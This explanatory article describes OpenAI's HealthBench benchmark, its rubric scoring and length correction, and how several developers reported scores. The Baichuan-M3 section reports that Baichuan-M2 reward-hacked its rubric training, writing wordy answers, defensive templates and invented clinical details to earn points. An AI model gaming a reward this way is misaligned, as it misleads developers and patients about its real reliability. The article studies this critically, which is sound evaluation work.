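# How other developers and researchers have used OpenAI's HealthBench

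## What HealthBench measures and how it was released

HealthBench tests how well language models handle conversations about health. OpenAI released it in May 2025 with its data and code. It contains 5,000 conversations, each ending with a user's message, and the model being tested writes the next reply. A second model, the grader, checks that reply against criteria that physicians wrote for that conversation. The points from these criteria add up to a score, which some sources report on a scale from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 100.

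Older medical tests for language models mostly took multiple-choice questions from doctors' exams. By 2025 models were scoring close to 100% on them, which left little to measure, as Ethan Goh of Stanford remarked in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. An exam question also supplies the facts needed to answer it, while people who type a symptom into a chatbot often leave some of those facts out.

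### The conversations and the criteria

OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries. Some of the conversations are synthetic, and others come from sessions in which people tried to make models fail. Some of the users are laypeople and others are health workers. The conversations cover 26 medical specialties and 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. OpenAI chose difficult conversations, so a score of 60 does not mean that a model gets four in ten everyday health questions wrong.

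Each conversation belongs to one of seven themes. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes what each theme is for. The counts below come from the documentation of Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version of the test for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software.

| Theme | What a good reply does | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Global health | Fits the advice to local diseases, resources and norms | 1,097 |
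| Responding under uncertainty | Admits doubt where the evidence or the case is unclear | 1,071 |
| Expertise-tailored communication | Suits a layperson or a professional, as needed | 919 |
| Context seeking | Notices missing facts and asks for them | 594 |
| Emergency referrals | Sends urgent cases to care, and only those | 482 |
| Health data tasks | Summarises notes, reads lab results, drafts documents | 477 |
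| Response depth | Gives neither too little detail nor too much | 360 |

Each conversation has its own list of criteria, called a rubric. HealthBench has 48,562 different criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a paper that presents a Chinese medical test of similar design. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points and falls under one of five "axes", or kinds of quality. Nearly three quarters of the criteria assess a reply's content, with completeness accounting for 39% and accuracy for 33%. The rest cover context awareness (16%), communication quality (8%) and instruction following (4%).

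### From a reply to a score

OpenAI grades HealthBench responses with its own model, GPT-4.1, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). The grader marks one criterion at a time as met or not met, so a full run needs tens of thousands of verdicts. The Decoder reported that OpenAI found GPT-4.1's verdicts agreed with those of physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other.

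The score for one conversation is then a simple fraction:

score = (points of all criteria met, negative ones included) ÷ (sum of the positive points in the rubric)

Take an invented case. A user has been taking ibuprofen for back pain, has just started on warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks whether it is fine to take both. (It generally is not: the combination raises the risk of bleeding.) Two replies might fare like this:

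| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | +8 | met | not met |
| Tells the user to ask a doctor or pharmacist before the next ibuprofen | +6 | met | met |
| Asks about bruising or other signs of bleeding | +4 | not met | not met |
| States that the combination is safe at normal doses | −9 | not met | met |
| Score | | 14 ÷ 18 = 0.78 | −3 ÷ 18 = −0.17 |

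The negative criterion does not count towards the 18 points available. Avoiding the mistake therefore earns nothing, while making it costs half the total.

Real rubrics can be harsher. Ravichandran and colleagues print one for replies to a clinician whose haemophilia patient keeps bleeding into a joint and has falling blood pressure. A reply gains 10 points if its first two sentences tell the clinician to call for help, and loses 10 if it never directs the clinician to emergency help. DR. INFO, the medical assistant they were testing, left the instruction out, so it did not gain the first 10 points and lost 10 for the omission. It gained 7 for mentioning fluids and ended at −3 out of 25.

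Most omissions lower the score by less than that. *ClinConsensus* calls the scoring "compensatory", meaning that points from one criterion can make up for another and that no criterion has to be met for the others to count. In the warfarin case, a reply that never explicitly mentions bleeding risk, but sends the user to a pharmacist and asks about bruises, still gets 10 out of 18 points. A HealthBench score therefore measures how much of the criteria the replies cover, not the share of replies that were safe or correct.

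Inspect Evals lists baselines from OpenAI's original paper. Physicians who wrote replies without AI scored 0.13, physicians with access to OpenAI's April 2025 models scored 0.48, and the models alone scored 0.49.

### Why a score can read exactly zero

The overall result is the average score over all conversations. A single conversation can have a negative score, as reply B did, because the code applies the cut-off at zero only to the average. The Inspect Evals documentation states the same rule.

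Raising negative values to zero before averaging, rather than after, can only increase the result. For example, two conversations with scores of 0.78 and −0.17 average 0.31, but the average is 0.39 if the negative score is first raised to zero. The pseudocode in Ravichandran and colleagues raises negative scores before averaging, so anyone who used it would get higher scores than OpenAI's code gives, especially on hard conversations, where penalties are common.

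The rule also explains why GPT-4o, OpenAI's main chat model of 2024, scored 32.0 on HealthBench but exactly 0.0 on HealthBench Hard in a chart that OpenAI published for its gpt-oss models. GPT-4o very likely earned points on some of the Hard conversations, but penalties on others pulled the average to zero or below. The chart cannot show how far below. If the cut-off had applied to each conversation separately, GPT-4o could have averaged 0.0 only by scoring zero or less on practically all of them.

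### HealthBench Hard and HealthBench Consensus

HealthBench Hard is a set of 1,000 HealthBench conversations that OpenAI chose because the leading models of the time scored low on them. The best model at the release, OpenAI's o3, scored 32. OpenAI's chart for GPT-5, a newer model, shows 46.2 for the version that reasons before it answers.

HealthBench Consensus keeps only criteria that several physicians agreed on. This leaves 34 behaviours, such as sending someone with signs of an emergency to hospital, across 3,671 conversations. Most models already do these things most of the time. GPT-4o, which scores 0.0 on Hard, scores 88.7 on Consensus, and o3 scores 92.8. In the GPT-5 chart, the smaller mini version scores 96.5 and the full version 95.7, which suggests that the top of the scale no longer separates good models from better ones.

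Developers may report any of the three scores in a model card under the name HealthBench, even though the scores for the same model can differ by 90 points.

### What OpenAI made public

HealthBench's code is in *simple-evals*, OpenAI's public GitHub repository. The repository's front page lists HealthBench under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, change and share the material, including commercially, as long as they keep the licence notice. The conversations and rubrics are also public.

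OpenAI announced in July 2025 that it would no longer update the repository for new models or results, though the reference version of HealthBench remains available there. The company says it might accept bug fixes but does not actively monitor proposed changes. Developers who want to know how a 2026 model performs on HealthBench have to run the test themselves or find someone who has.

Anyone with access to a model and the money to pay for grading can run HealthBench. The main benefit of the release is that outsiders can check developers' claims and test models whose makers never reported a score. The drawback is that developers can also train on the material. Because the rubrics assign points, they are almost ready to use as a reward signal in rubric-based reinforcement learning, where a grader scores a model's answers against a rubric during training and the training process reinforces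 whatever earned points. *RubricsTree* (2026) used patient-facing conversations from HealthBench Consensus to train a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, and also evaluated it on HealthBench Consensus. The paper discloses this, and the reward came from its own rubrics. But a score alone doesn't show whether a model was trained on HealthBench conversations.

### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026 OpenAI released a second test, HealthBench Professional, alongside a free version of ChatGPT for American clinicians. The test has 525 physician-written conversations about work that clinicians bring to a chatbot, covering consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. About a third come from "red teaming", in which physicians deliberately looked for weaknesses in the models, and OpenAI overrepresented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI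 says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. OpenAI has also made this dataset public on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

OpenAI had physicians respond to the same conversations with unlimited time and web access, and their replies scored 43.7. GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's current model, scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8, and xAI's Grok 4.20 36.1.

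The 4.4-point lead over physicians was measured on a deliberately skewed set of cases, and OpenAI both built the set and ran the comparison. The gap between GPT-5.4 on its own and GPT-5.4 in the clinicians' product is more than twice as large. The Decoder noted that nobody yet knows how much of that gap comes from the clinical setup and how much from how OpenAI built the test.

OpenAI still uses the original HealthBench alongside HealthBench Professional, and named both among its health evaluations in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). In *InclusionMed* (2026), the InclusionMed Collaboration ran both tests for a new index of medical AI but kept only Professional, because the original did not distinguish well enough between current models.

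### The correction for length

A longer reply has more chances to meet positive criteria. A developer can therefore raise a score by making a model wordier, without making it any more useful to a patient. OpenAI acknowledged the problem in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and began to report length-adjusted scores. To find the size of the correction, it ran several of its own models at different settings for verbosity and measured how the score moved with length. On a scale of 0 to 100 the rule is:

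adjusted score = raw score − c × (length in characters − 2,000) ÷ 500

A reply of 2,000 characters, perhaps 300 words of English, keeps its score. Longer replies lose points and shorter ones gain them. The coefficient c depends on the test, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives the same four values as the earlier card:

| Test | c, in points per 500 characters | Change at an average of 4,000 characters |
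|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 2.99 | −12.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 3.92 | −15.7 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.20 | −0.8 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1.47 | −5.9 |

Only the final answer counts towards the length, not any reasoning the model writes first, as the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) specifies when it applies the formula to a medical model. Because the correction is linear, correcting each reply's score and then averaging gives the same result as correcting the average, provided the cut-off at zero is applied last.

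GPT-5.4 had a raw score of 51.9 on HealthBench Professional, and its replies averaged 3,308 characters. That is 1,308 characters over the 2,000-character mark, so the length adjustment subtracts 3.8 points, which gives the 48.1 reported at launch. On the original HealthBench, the adjustment raised the score of GPT-5.3 Instant, a faster model with short replies, from 47.9 to 49.6.

The correction for length can determine where a wordy model ranks. Of the five models in the GPT-5.5 card, GPT-5.1 has the highest raw HealthBench score (64.2) but the lowest adjusted score (50.9). The same coefficients may not suit other companies' models, since OpenAI estimated them using its own models.

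OpenAI also used an "updated implementation" of HealthBench for the card and recomputed older models' scores, but the card doesn't describe what changed. It lists a raw score of 41.6 for GPT-5 on HealthBench Hard, while the 2025 chart lists 46.2 for GPT-5's reasoning version. Even raw scores from OpenAI are therefore safe to compare only when they come from the same document.

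## Scores reported by OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and xAI

Developers that publish scores for their own models also choose the settings, the rival models and the version of the test. These scores are easiest to interpret within a single document, where the conditions stay the same. OpenAI published a set of such scores on 5 August 2025, three months after releasing HealthBench.

### gpt-oss at three levels of effort

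OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They have about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. Users can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high, which changes how long the model works on a problem before it answers. OpenAI ran three versions of HealthBench at each setting:

| Model and effort | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
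|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, low | 53.0 | 22.8 | 90.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b, medium | 55.9 | 26.9 | 90.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high | 57.6 | 30.0 | 89.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low | 40.4 | 9.0 | 84.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium | 41.8 | 12.9 | 83.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high | 42.5 | 10.8 | 82.6 |

At high effort, the larger model came close to o3, which scored 59.8 on HealthBench and 31.6 on Hard. It scored well above o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model that scored 50.1 and 17.5.

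Extra reasoning helped much less with health than with mathematics. When gpt-oss-120b went from low to high reasoning effort, it gained 4.6 points on HealthBench and 7.2 on HealthBench Hard, while its score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, rose from 50.4 to 92.5. The smaller gpt-oss-20b gained only 2.1 points on HealthBench, and its Hard score fell from 12.9 at medium effort to 10.8 at high. OpenAI gives no margins of error, so that drop may be chance, but the smaller model's Consensus score also fell with each increase in effort.

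Model size seems to matter more on HealthBench than on mathematics. At high effort, the two models score almost the same on AIME 2025 (92.5 and 91.7 without tools) but are 15 points apart on HealthBench. One likely reason is that a model can reach the answer to a mathematics problem by checking its work, while a health reply loses points for facts the model doesn't know or leaves out.

OpenAI called the results a large improvement in the trade-off between health performance and cost, and wrote that open models may matter most in global health, where privacy and cost can be constraints. It also warned that the models "do not replace a medical professional" and are not intended to diagnose or treat disease.

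The access argument is stronger for gpt-oss-120b than for gpt-oss-20b. The 120b model needs a graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, while the 20b model runs on machines with 16 GB, so a clinic with little money is more likely to choose the 20b model. OpenAI describes the 20b model as slightly better than o1, its older reasoning model, and the 20b model did score slightly higher on HealthBench (42.5 against 41.8). But it scored lower than o1 on Consensus (82.6 against 91.5). The 20b model had the lowest Consensus score of the seven models in OpenAI's chart, six points below GPT-4o, which it easily beat on the other two tests.

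A low score on HealthBench Consensus should worry anyone planning to deploy a model, because Consensus covers the basics that physicians agreed on. Failing on those is harder to excuse than missing a detail. Even gpt-oss-120b scores one to two points below o1, o3-mini and o4-mini on Consensus.

Anyone can download the models and repeat OpenAI's measurements. Baichuan, a Chinese developer, later compared its own medical models with gpt-oss-120b.

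### Meta's Muse Spark

Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its reorganised AI division, in April 2026. The HealthBench Hard score Meta reported became one of the main results of the launch. According to VentureBeat, Muse Spark scored 42.8, ahead of GPT-5.4 (40.1), Gemini 3.1 Pro (20.6) and Claude Opus 4.6 (14.8). Grok 4.2 scored 20.3.

Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* sets out how the company got its numbers:

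- Meta used the simple-evals implementation on all 1,000 conversations.
- A GPT-4.1 model served as the grader.
- Each model answered each conversation once.
- Every model ran at its highest reasoning setting, such as "xhigh" for GPT and "max" for Claude.
- For each rival, Meta reported whichever was higher: the developer's published score or the score from Meta's own run.

The last rule can only help Meta's rivals, because it takes the higher of two scores. But it guards against a careless run by Meta only if the rival has published a score. Anthropic's system cards of May and July 2026 report scores on other versions of HealthBench but not on HealthBench Hard. Meta doesn't mark which of its figures came from developers and which from its own runs.

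The lead over Gemini, Grok and Claude is too large to put down to chance. The lead over GPT-5.4 is 2.7 points, from one attempt per conversation and with no margin of error. Suppose that scores on individual conversations have a standard deviation of 35 points. An average over 1,000 conversations then has a standard error of about 1.1 points, and the difference between two independent averages has one of about 1.6. A gap of 2.7 would be suggestive but not firm. (Both models answered the same conversations, which probably makes the real uncertainty somewhat smaller.)

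Longer answers could also explain Muse Spark's lead over GPT-5.4. The simple-evals code predates OpenAI's length correction, so Meta's scores are presumably not adjusted for length, and Meta does not give answer lengths in its methodology. OpenAI's correction for HealthBench Hard is 3.92 points per 500 characters. At that rate, Muse Spark's answers would need to average only about 345 characters (roughly 50 words) more than GPT-5.4's to account for the whole lead. They would need to average about 2,800 characters more than Gemini's to account for that gap.

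Fortune (2026) reported that Muse Spark "beat all rival models" on the test, which is true of the four models in Meta's comparison. Meta left out GPT-5, which may have done better. Muse Spark scored 42.8 on HealthBench Hard, and OpenAI has published two scores for GPT-5, 46.2 and 41.6.

Meta trained Muse Spark specifically for health. In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta writes that over 1,000 physicians helped it curate training data for "more factual and comprehensive responses". More of HealthBench's criteria concern completeness than any other quality, so this kind of training should raise the score even if Meta never used a HealthBench conversation. The score doesn't show whether the training makes the model more useful to patients.

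Readers had some reason to be careful with Meta's own figures. *Life After Llama*, an article on the launch, says critics had accused Meta of letting benchmark answers into the training data for Llama 4, its previous model. The article gives no evidence that this happened with Muse Spark, and it attributes the HealthBench result to "Meta's tests".

Meta's evaluation report for Muse Spark 1.1 compares the model with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For tests outside coding and agentic work, Meta again uses the more favourable score for each rival unless it notes an exception.

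### The order reverses on a medical exam

Meta also ran MedXpertQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions covering many medical specialties. The text version has 2,450 questions with ten possible answers each. Gemini 3.1 Pro led on this test with 71.5 and Muse Spark scored 52.6, although Gemini was 22 points behind Muse Spark on HealthBench Hard.

A second version of MedXpertQA has 2,000 questions with clinical images, such as X-rays and photographs of skin conditions, and five possible answers each. Gemini led again by a smaller margin, scoring 81.3 to Muse Spark's 78.4.

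MedXpertQA questions supply the facts, as exam questions do, and the model is graded only on the letter it chose, which Meta extracted with gpt-oss-120b. The length and tone of the answer don't matter. In HealthBench Hard, the model has to decide what to bring up, what to ask, how much to explain and when to tell someone to seek care, so it can lose most of the points even if it knows the correct diagnosis.

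Gemini probably scored 20.6 because its replies omit things that earn points under the physicians' criteria, or do things that lose points. A lack of medical knowledge is a less likely cause, since Gemini picked the right answer out of ten 71.5% of the time, where guessing would get 10%. Its answers could be too short, or it could be answering without asking for missing facts. Meta's totals can't show which, because they aren't broken down by criterion.

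Muse Spark's lead on HealthBench Hard is evidence that it writes the kind of replies HealthBench rewards, but not that it knows more medicine than Gemini. The MedXpertQA result suggests that Gemini knows more. Someone choosing a model to answer patients' questions might give HealthBench more weight, while someone who wants a second opinion on a well-described case might look first at MedXpertQA, though neither test measures what happens to patients afterwards.

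### Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated 28 May, reports results on HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI had released the month before. It was probably Anthropic's first card to do so, because the previous one was for Claude Opus 4.7, a model OpenAI had already included in its launch comparison for the benchmark.

After length adjustment, Opus 4.8 scored 55.8, Opus 4.7 scored 51.9 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from a smaller line, scored 41.7. Anthropic ran each model at its maximum effort, averaged five trials and showed 95% confidence intervals. Sonnet 4.6 was also the grader. Its own answers scored lowest of the three, but a grader from the same developer could still favour related models.

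The scores for Opus 4.7 show how much test conditions can matter. Anthropic measured 51.9, which is 4.9 points higher than the 47.0 OpenAI had measured. OpenAI scored GPT-5.4 at 48.1, which is 1.1 points above its own score for Opus 4.7 but 3.8 points below Anthropic's. The choice of grader, the effort setting or the prompt could explain the difference, but the published figures aren't enough to separate their effects.

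Two months later Anthropic added the original HealthBench and changed the grader. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, gives these raw scores:

| Model | HealthBench | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.1 | 73.4 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 62.5 | 70.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2 | 62.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.8 | 60.3 |

Anthropic used Opus 4.8 as the grader this time, so the model also graded its own answers. Anthropic again ran every model at maximum effort and averaged five trials. It gave the models no tools or custom system prompts, which matters when comparing their scores with those of products such as ChatGPT for Clinicians.

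### What length does to Claude Opus 5

After the length adjustment, Opus 5's score on HealthBench Professional falls from 73.4 to 59.8. That is a reduction of 13.6 points. Anthropic says it followed OpenAI's published method but doesn't print the average length, which can be worked out if the usual coefficient of 1.47 points per 500 characters applies:

2,000 + (13.6 ÷ 1.47) × 500 ≈ 6,600 characters

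This is about 1,000 words per answer, twice GPT-5.4's average on the same test. On the original HealthBench, Opus 5's score falls from 67.1 to 57.8. Given that test's coefficient of 2.99, the drop implies that Opus 5's answers averaged only about 3,600 characters. HealthBench Professional includes requests to draft documents and summarise research, which may be why the answers were so much longer there.

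The adjustment makes Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 look smaller. Its raw score on Professional is 13.1 points higher, but its adjusted score is only 4.0 points above the 55.8 that Anthropic reported for Opus 4.8 in May. The second comparison is rough because the grader changed. Much of the raw gain probably came from writing more. In safety testing, Anthropic also found that Opus 5's responses tend to be longer and more detailed than is desirable in some harm-reduction contexts, meaning conversations that aim to make a risky activity less dangerous.

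A clinician who asks for a referral letter or a review of treatment options may want 1,000 words, and the additional criteria that a longer answer meets may be useful. OpenAI's length correction may also fit Claude poorly at this length. However, Opus 5's raw score of 73.4 is 14 points above the 59.0 that OpenAI published for ChatGPT for Clinicians, but the lead is 0.8 points when both scores are adjusted. That is much smaller than the 4.9-point difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores for Opus 4.7.

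LLM Reference, a site that collects developers' results, warns that OpenAI's Professional score for GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model, is not comparable with the scores in Anthropic's system cards, even though both companies use the same 525 conversations.

### Gemini, Grok and clinical products

The figures so far for Google's and xAI's models come from competitors. OpenAI tested them on HealthBench Professional, and Meta tested them on HealthBench Hard. These are outside tests, but neither company was disinterested, because each included its own model in the comparison and reported that it scored highest.

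Gemini and Grok both score much higher on Professional than on Hard. The two benchmarks contain different conversations, and the Professional scores are corrected for length while the Hard scores apparently are not, so the gap doesn't show that the models are better at clinicians' work than at patients' questions. Comparing the two models within each benchmark is more informative. Gemini beats Grok by 7.7 points on Professional, but they are practically level on Hard.

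In its card for Grok 4.6, xAI states that the model is not intended for autonomous high-stakes decisions in medicine without human oversight and expert validation. OpenAI gives a similar warning about gpt-oss. Despite high scores, neither company presents its model as a substitute for a clinician.

Clinical software vendors such as Corti and Medscape also advertise HealthBench scores. Their products may combine a language model with search, medical references and the vendor's own instructions, so a product's score can differ from the score of the model inside it, as the gap between GPT-5.4 and ChatGPT for Clinicians shows.

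## Baichuan and other Chinese developers

Wang Xiaochuan, the former chief executive of the Chinese search company Sogou, founded Baichuan Intelligence, an AI company that now focuses on medicine. Baichuan used HealthBench as the main public benchmark for its last three medical models, M2 (August 2025), M3 (early 2026) and M4 (June 2026). Its technical reports describe a training method for these models that works much like HealthBench.

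### Baichuan-M2 and the 32-point line

Baichuan released M2, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, within a week of gpt-oss. M2 is about a quarter of the size of gpt-oss-120b. Baichuan reported scores of 60.1 on HealthBench, 34.7 on HealthBench Hard and 91.5 on HealthBench Consensus, compared with 57.6, 30 and 90 for gpt-oss-120b.

TMTPost reported that a compressed version of M2 runs on a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, which cuts the cost of deployment to about $1,400. That would suit a hospital that wants to keep patient data on its own machines. The card's memory limits how much text M2 can handle at once. The most compressed version can handle about 21,000 tokens (word fragments), including the model's answer, and a less compressed one about 10,000.

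Dou, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) write in *Baichuan-M2* that M2 and GPT-5 were the only models in the world to have scored above 32 on HealthBench Hard. That threshold is roughly o3's score and has no medical meaning. M2 scored 34.7, about three points above o3 and 11.5 below GPT-5, which scored 46.2. M2's score was much closer to that of gpt-oss-120b, which fell just short of 32, than to GPT-5's.

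Baichuan also asked medical experts to compare M2 with gpt-oss-120b on 57 complex cases from Chinese hospitals. The experts preferred M2's communication in 67% of comparisons, its diagnosis in 43% and its handling of safety in 34%. Baichuan says M2 was still ahead on safety, which means that at least about a third of the safety comparisons were ties. These results are some evidence that M2's advantage extends beyond HealthBench, though the advantage was clearest in communication. Baichuan attributes part of the advantage to M2 following Chinese clinical guidelines more closely.

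### How Baichuan trained M2

Baichuan started from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba. It trained the model further on medical texts and then on 2 million example answers, about a fifth of them medical. Reinforcement learning came last, first on questions with a single right answer and then on open questions with rubrics. The final stage added simulated consultations, which run in a loop:

1. A patient simulator plays the patient. Its script combines a de-identified medical record with a personality and a social background, so a patient with little money may resist an expensive treatment. One part of the simulator checks each reply against the record, to stop the patient from inventing symptoms or giving away facts that the doctor should have to ask for.
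2. A second model, the rubric generator, reads the conversation so far and writes criteria for the next reply. Doctors helped make its training examples by choosing criteria from a language model's drafts and giving each one a whole-number weight from −10 to 10.
3. M2 writes several replies to the same conversation. A grader checks them against the criteria and turns the points into a reward between 0 and 1.
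4. The training makes replies with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

Baichuan tested the generator by comparing its rubrics with those of medical experts on 100 cases, and found 92.7% agreement. The standard for agreement was low, because two criteria counted as consistent if they assessed the same quality. A criterion requiring the right diagnosis could therefore count as consistent with one requiring a different diagnosis.

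Baichuan found that rubrics pushed M2 to "cover everything", so it added a bonus for shorter answers:

bonus = 4 ÷ √(length in tokens)

An output of 1,600 tokens earns 0.10 and one of 400 tokens earns 0.20, which is a lot when the rubric reward cannot exceed 1. To stop M2 from simply writing less, Baichuan pays the bonus only when the replies to a prompt are already good enough as a group and the reply in question ranks high enough among them. (Anyone reproducing this should note that the text puts the cut-off at the 80th percentile, while the formula uses the 20th.)

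Baichuan tested the bonus on a random subset of HealthBench, where M2's answers became shorter while its scores held up. Baichuan therefore used HealthBench during development as well as for the final results. If the team chose its settings using those scores, the final score is probably slightly too high, because it includes the same conversations. This does not show that Baichuan trained M2 on HealthBench's conversations or criteria. The training prompts the team describes came from medical records, reference works and synthetic scenarios.

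### A reward that follows HealthBench's formula

The M2 team cites HealthBench for the step that converts points into a reward. The formula itself appears in the report on the next model, by Dou, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), *Baichuan-M3*:

reward = (points of all criteria met + total size of the possible penalties) ÷ (sum of all weights, ignoring minus signs)

In the invented warfarin case from earlier, with 18 points available and a possible penalty of 9, the two replies come out like this:

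| | Points | HealthBench score | Baichuan's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A, which warns about bleeding | 14 | 0.78 | (14 + 9) ÷ 27 = 0.85 |
| Reply B, which calls the combination safe | −3 | −0.17 | (−3 + 9) ÷ 27 = 0.22 |

Baichuan's version can't go below zero, which is convenient for training. Otherwise the two formulas differ only in scale, so for any given rubric they rank replies in the same order.

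HealthBench's physicians wrote its conversations and criteria, whereas Baichuan's generator wrote most of those used to train M2. M2's score therefore shows that training on one set of rubrics carries over to another set that M2 may not have seen. But it is weaker evidence of general medical ability than the same score from a model with no rubric training.

### Baichuan-M3 and its claim to the record

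M3 is a much larger open-weight model, with 235 billion parameters. *Baichuan-M3* acknowledges that M2's training method was "highly susceptible" to reward hacking, in which a model earns points without doing what the points are meant to encourage. M2's answers became wordy, relied on defensive templates or included made-up details. Once M2 met the common criteria, it added rarer clinical details to gain the remaining points, which gave it more chances to be wrong.

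Baichuan blamed rubrics based only on the question, which stay the same however the model answers, so the model can learn what usually scores well. For M3, Baichuan added criteria that change during training. A software agent looks for high-scoring answers with hidden faults and drafts criteria to penalize those faults, and human experts check the drafts. Baichuan adopts a new criterion only if many answers violate it and retires it once violations have almost disappeared.

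HealthBench's criteria are fixed, as M2's were, so the habits that Baichuan tried to train out of M3 could have raised M2's score on the test.

M3 scored 65.1 on HealthBench and 44.4 on HealthBench Hard. GPT-5.2-High, OpenAI's model at a high reasoning setting, scored 63.3 and 42.0 in the same comparison. Baichuan doesn't report the length of the answers. By OpenAI's correction for length, if M3's answers averaged only about 300 characters more than GPT-5.2-High's, the extra length would account for either lead.

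The team also claims a new record on HealthBench Hard. M3 beat every model in Baichuan's comparison, but the comparison leaves out GPT-5, which scored 46.2 in Baichuan's earlier M2 report, 1.8 points higher than M3. OpenAI later reported 41.6 for GPT-5, but it used a changed implementation, so that score doesn't establish that M3 set a record.

### What the score missed: HealthBench-Hallu

With M3, Baichuan introduced HealthBench-Hallu, which measures how often a model makes false claims in its answers to HealthBench conversations. GPT-5 first splits each answer into single factual claims. A search agent then looks for evidence in medical sources and labels each claim as supported, refuted or uncertain. A refuted claim counts fully and an uncertain one counts half:

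hallucination rate = (refuted claims + 0.5 × uncertain claims) ÷ all claims

Baichuan used a similar fact checker during M3's training, with a smaller model to extract the claims and a store of earlier verdicts to save time. Under a simple penalty for false claims, the model could have reduced the penalty by adding trivial true statements or saying very little. Baichuan therefore grouped repeated claims, gave more weight to claims central to the answer, and made the penalty depend on the rubric reward. It is almost zero below a reward of 0.75, half strength at 0.85 and nearly full strength above 0.95.

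In the warfarin case, any false claim in reply A would receive about half the full penalty. Reply B makes a dangerous false claim but would get almost no penalty, because its rubric reward is only 0.22. Training would still discourage reply B, but only because the rubric happens to include a criterion against that mistake.

Baichuan then compared M3 with a version that had not had this factual training. The last column below follows from the other two rates:

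| Model | HealthBench | Refuted | Uncertain | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3 | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% | 3.5% |
| M3 without factual training | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.2-High | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% | 3.8% |
| M2 | 60.1 | 5.73% | 5.43% | 8.4% |

The version of M3 without factual training scored 1.1 points higher on HealthBench, although its claims were almost twice as likely to be refuted. An answer with 40 claims would contain nearly two false ones on average, compared with one for the finished M3. HealthBench can miss these errors because it deducts points only for mistakes that a criterion covers. An otherwise complete answer with a wrong dose may lose no points if no criterion addresses the dose.

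M3's advantage over GPT-5.2-High is less secure. GPT-5.2-High had slightly fewer refuted claims, and M3 comes out ahead because it had fewer uncertain ones. M3 had also trained against a version of the same checker, while GPT-5.2-High had not. The factual training gave the finished M3 the same head start on hallucination rate over the other version of M3, but comparing those two versions is still stronger evidence of the weakness in HealthBench, because their HealthBench scores did not reflect the difference.

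### Baichuan-M4

Baichuan developed M4 with researchers at Tsinghua University. M4 is a closed system, so outsiders can't download it and repeat the test as they can with M2 and M3. It can search medical literature, keep a long-term record of a patient and pass tasks to other agents.

*Baichuan-M4* (Yang, Dou, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that M4 leads GPT-5.5 by 15.9 points on HealthBench Hard, but its text doesn't give either model's score. A favourable article from the technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), *AI看病成为医患新包袱* (2026), reports that M4 scored 68.6 on HealthBench and 49.7 on Hard, which implies a score of 33.8 for GPT-5.5 on Hard.

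GPT-5.5's score is surprisingly low. Baichuan had reported 42.0 for the older GPT-5.2-High, and Meta had reported 40.1 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 might have written shorter answers, or Baichuan might have run it at a lower reasoning setting or graded it differently. If length were the whole explanation, M4's answers would have to be about 2,000 characters (some 300 words) longer on average. M4's training shortens its hidden reasoning to a sixth of the original length but does not shorten the final answer.

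The M4 report also doesn't make clear whether M4 used its search tools on HealthBench and HealthBench Hard. If it did, and GPT-5.5 had none, the 15.9-point difference would be between a medical system with search tools and a model without them. The report specifies that M4 worked without external tools only for HealthBench Professional, where it scored 55.1 against 51.8 for GPT-5.5.

OpenAI chose the conversations in HealthBench Hard for difficulty, not urgency, so a lead on Hard does not show how well M4 handles emergencies. Baichuan describes Hard as a test of complex reasoning in high-risk and emergency situations, but the earlier M2 report described the conversations more accurately as realistic questions from doctors and ordinary users.

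*百川发布新一代医疗增强大模型 M4* (杨, 2026) repeated Baichuan's claim that M4 ranked first in the world on HealthBench, HealthBench Hard and HealthBench Professional. On Hard, M4's 49.7 does beat 46.2, a score M3 had failed to reach. On Professional, the claim conflicts with scores that were already public. Anthropic had published a length-adjusted 55.8 for Claude Opus 4.8 in May, and OpenAI had published 59.0 for ChatGPT for Clinicians in April. Baichuan compared M4 with the older Opus 4.7.

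The 3.3-point lead over GPT-5.5 on Professional is also uncertain, because the article doesn't state whether either score includes the length correction. That correction alone changed GPT-5.4's score by 3.8 points.

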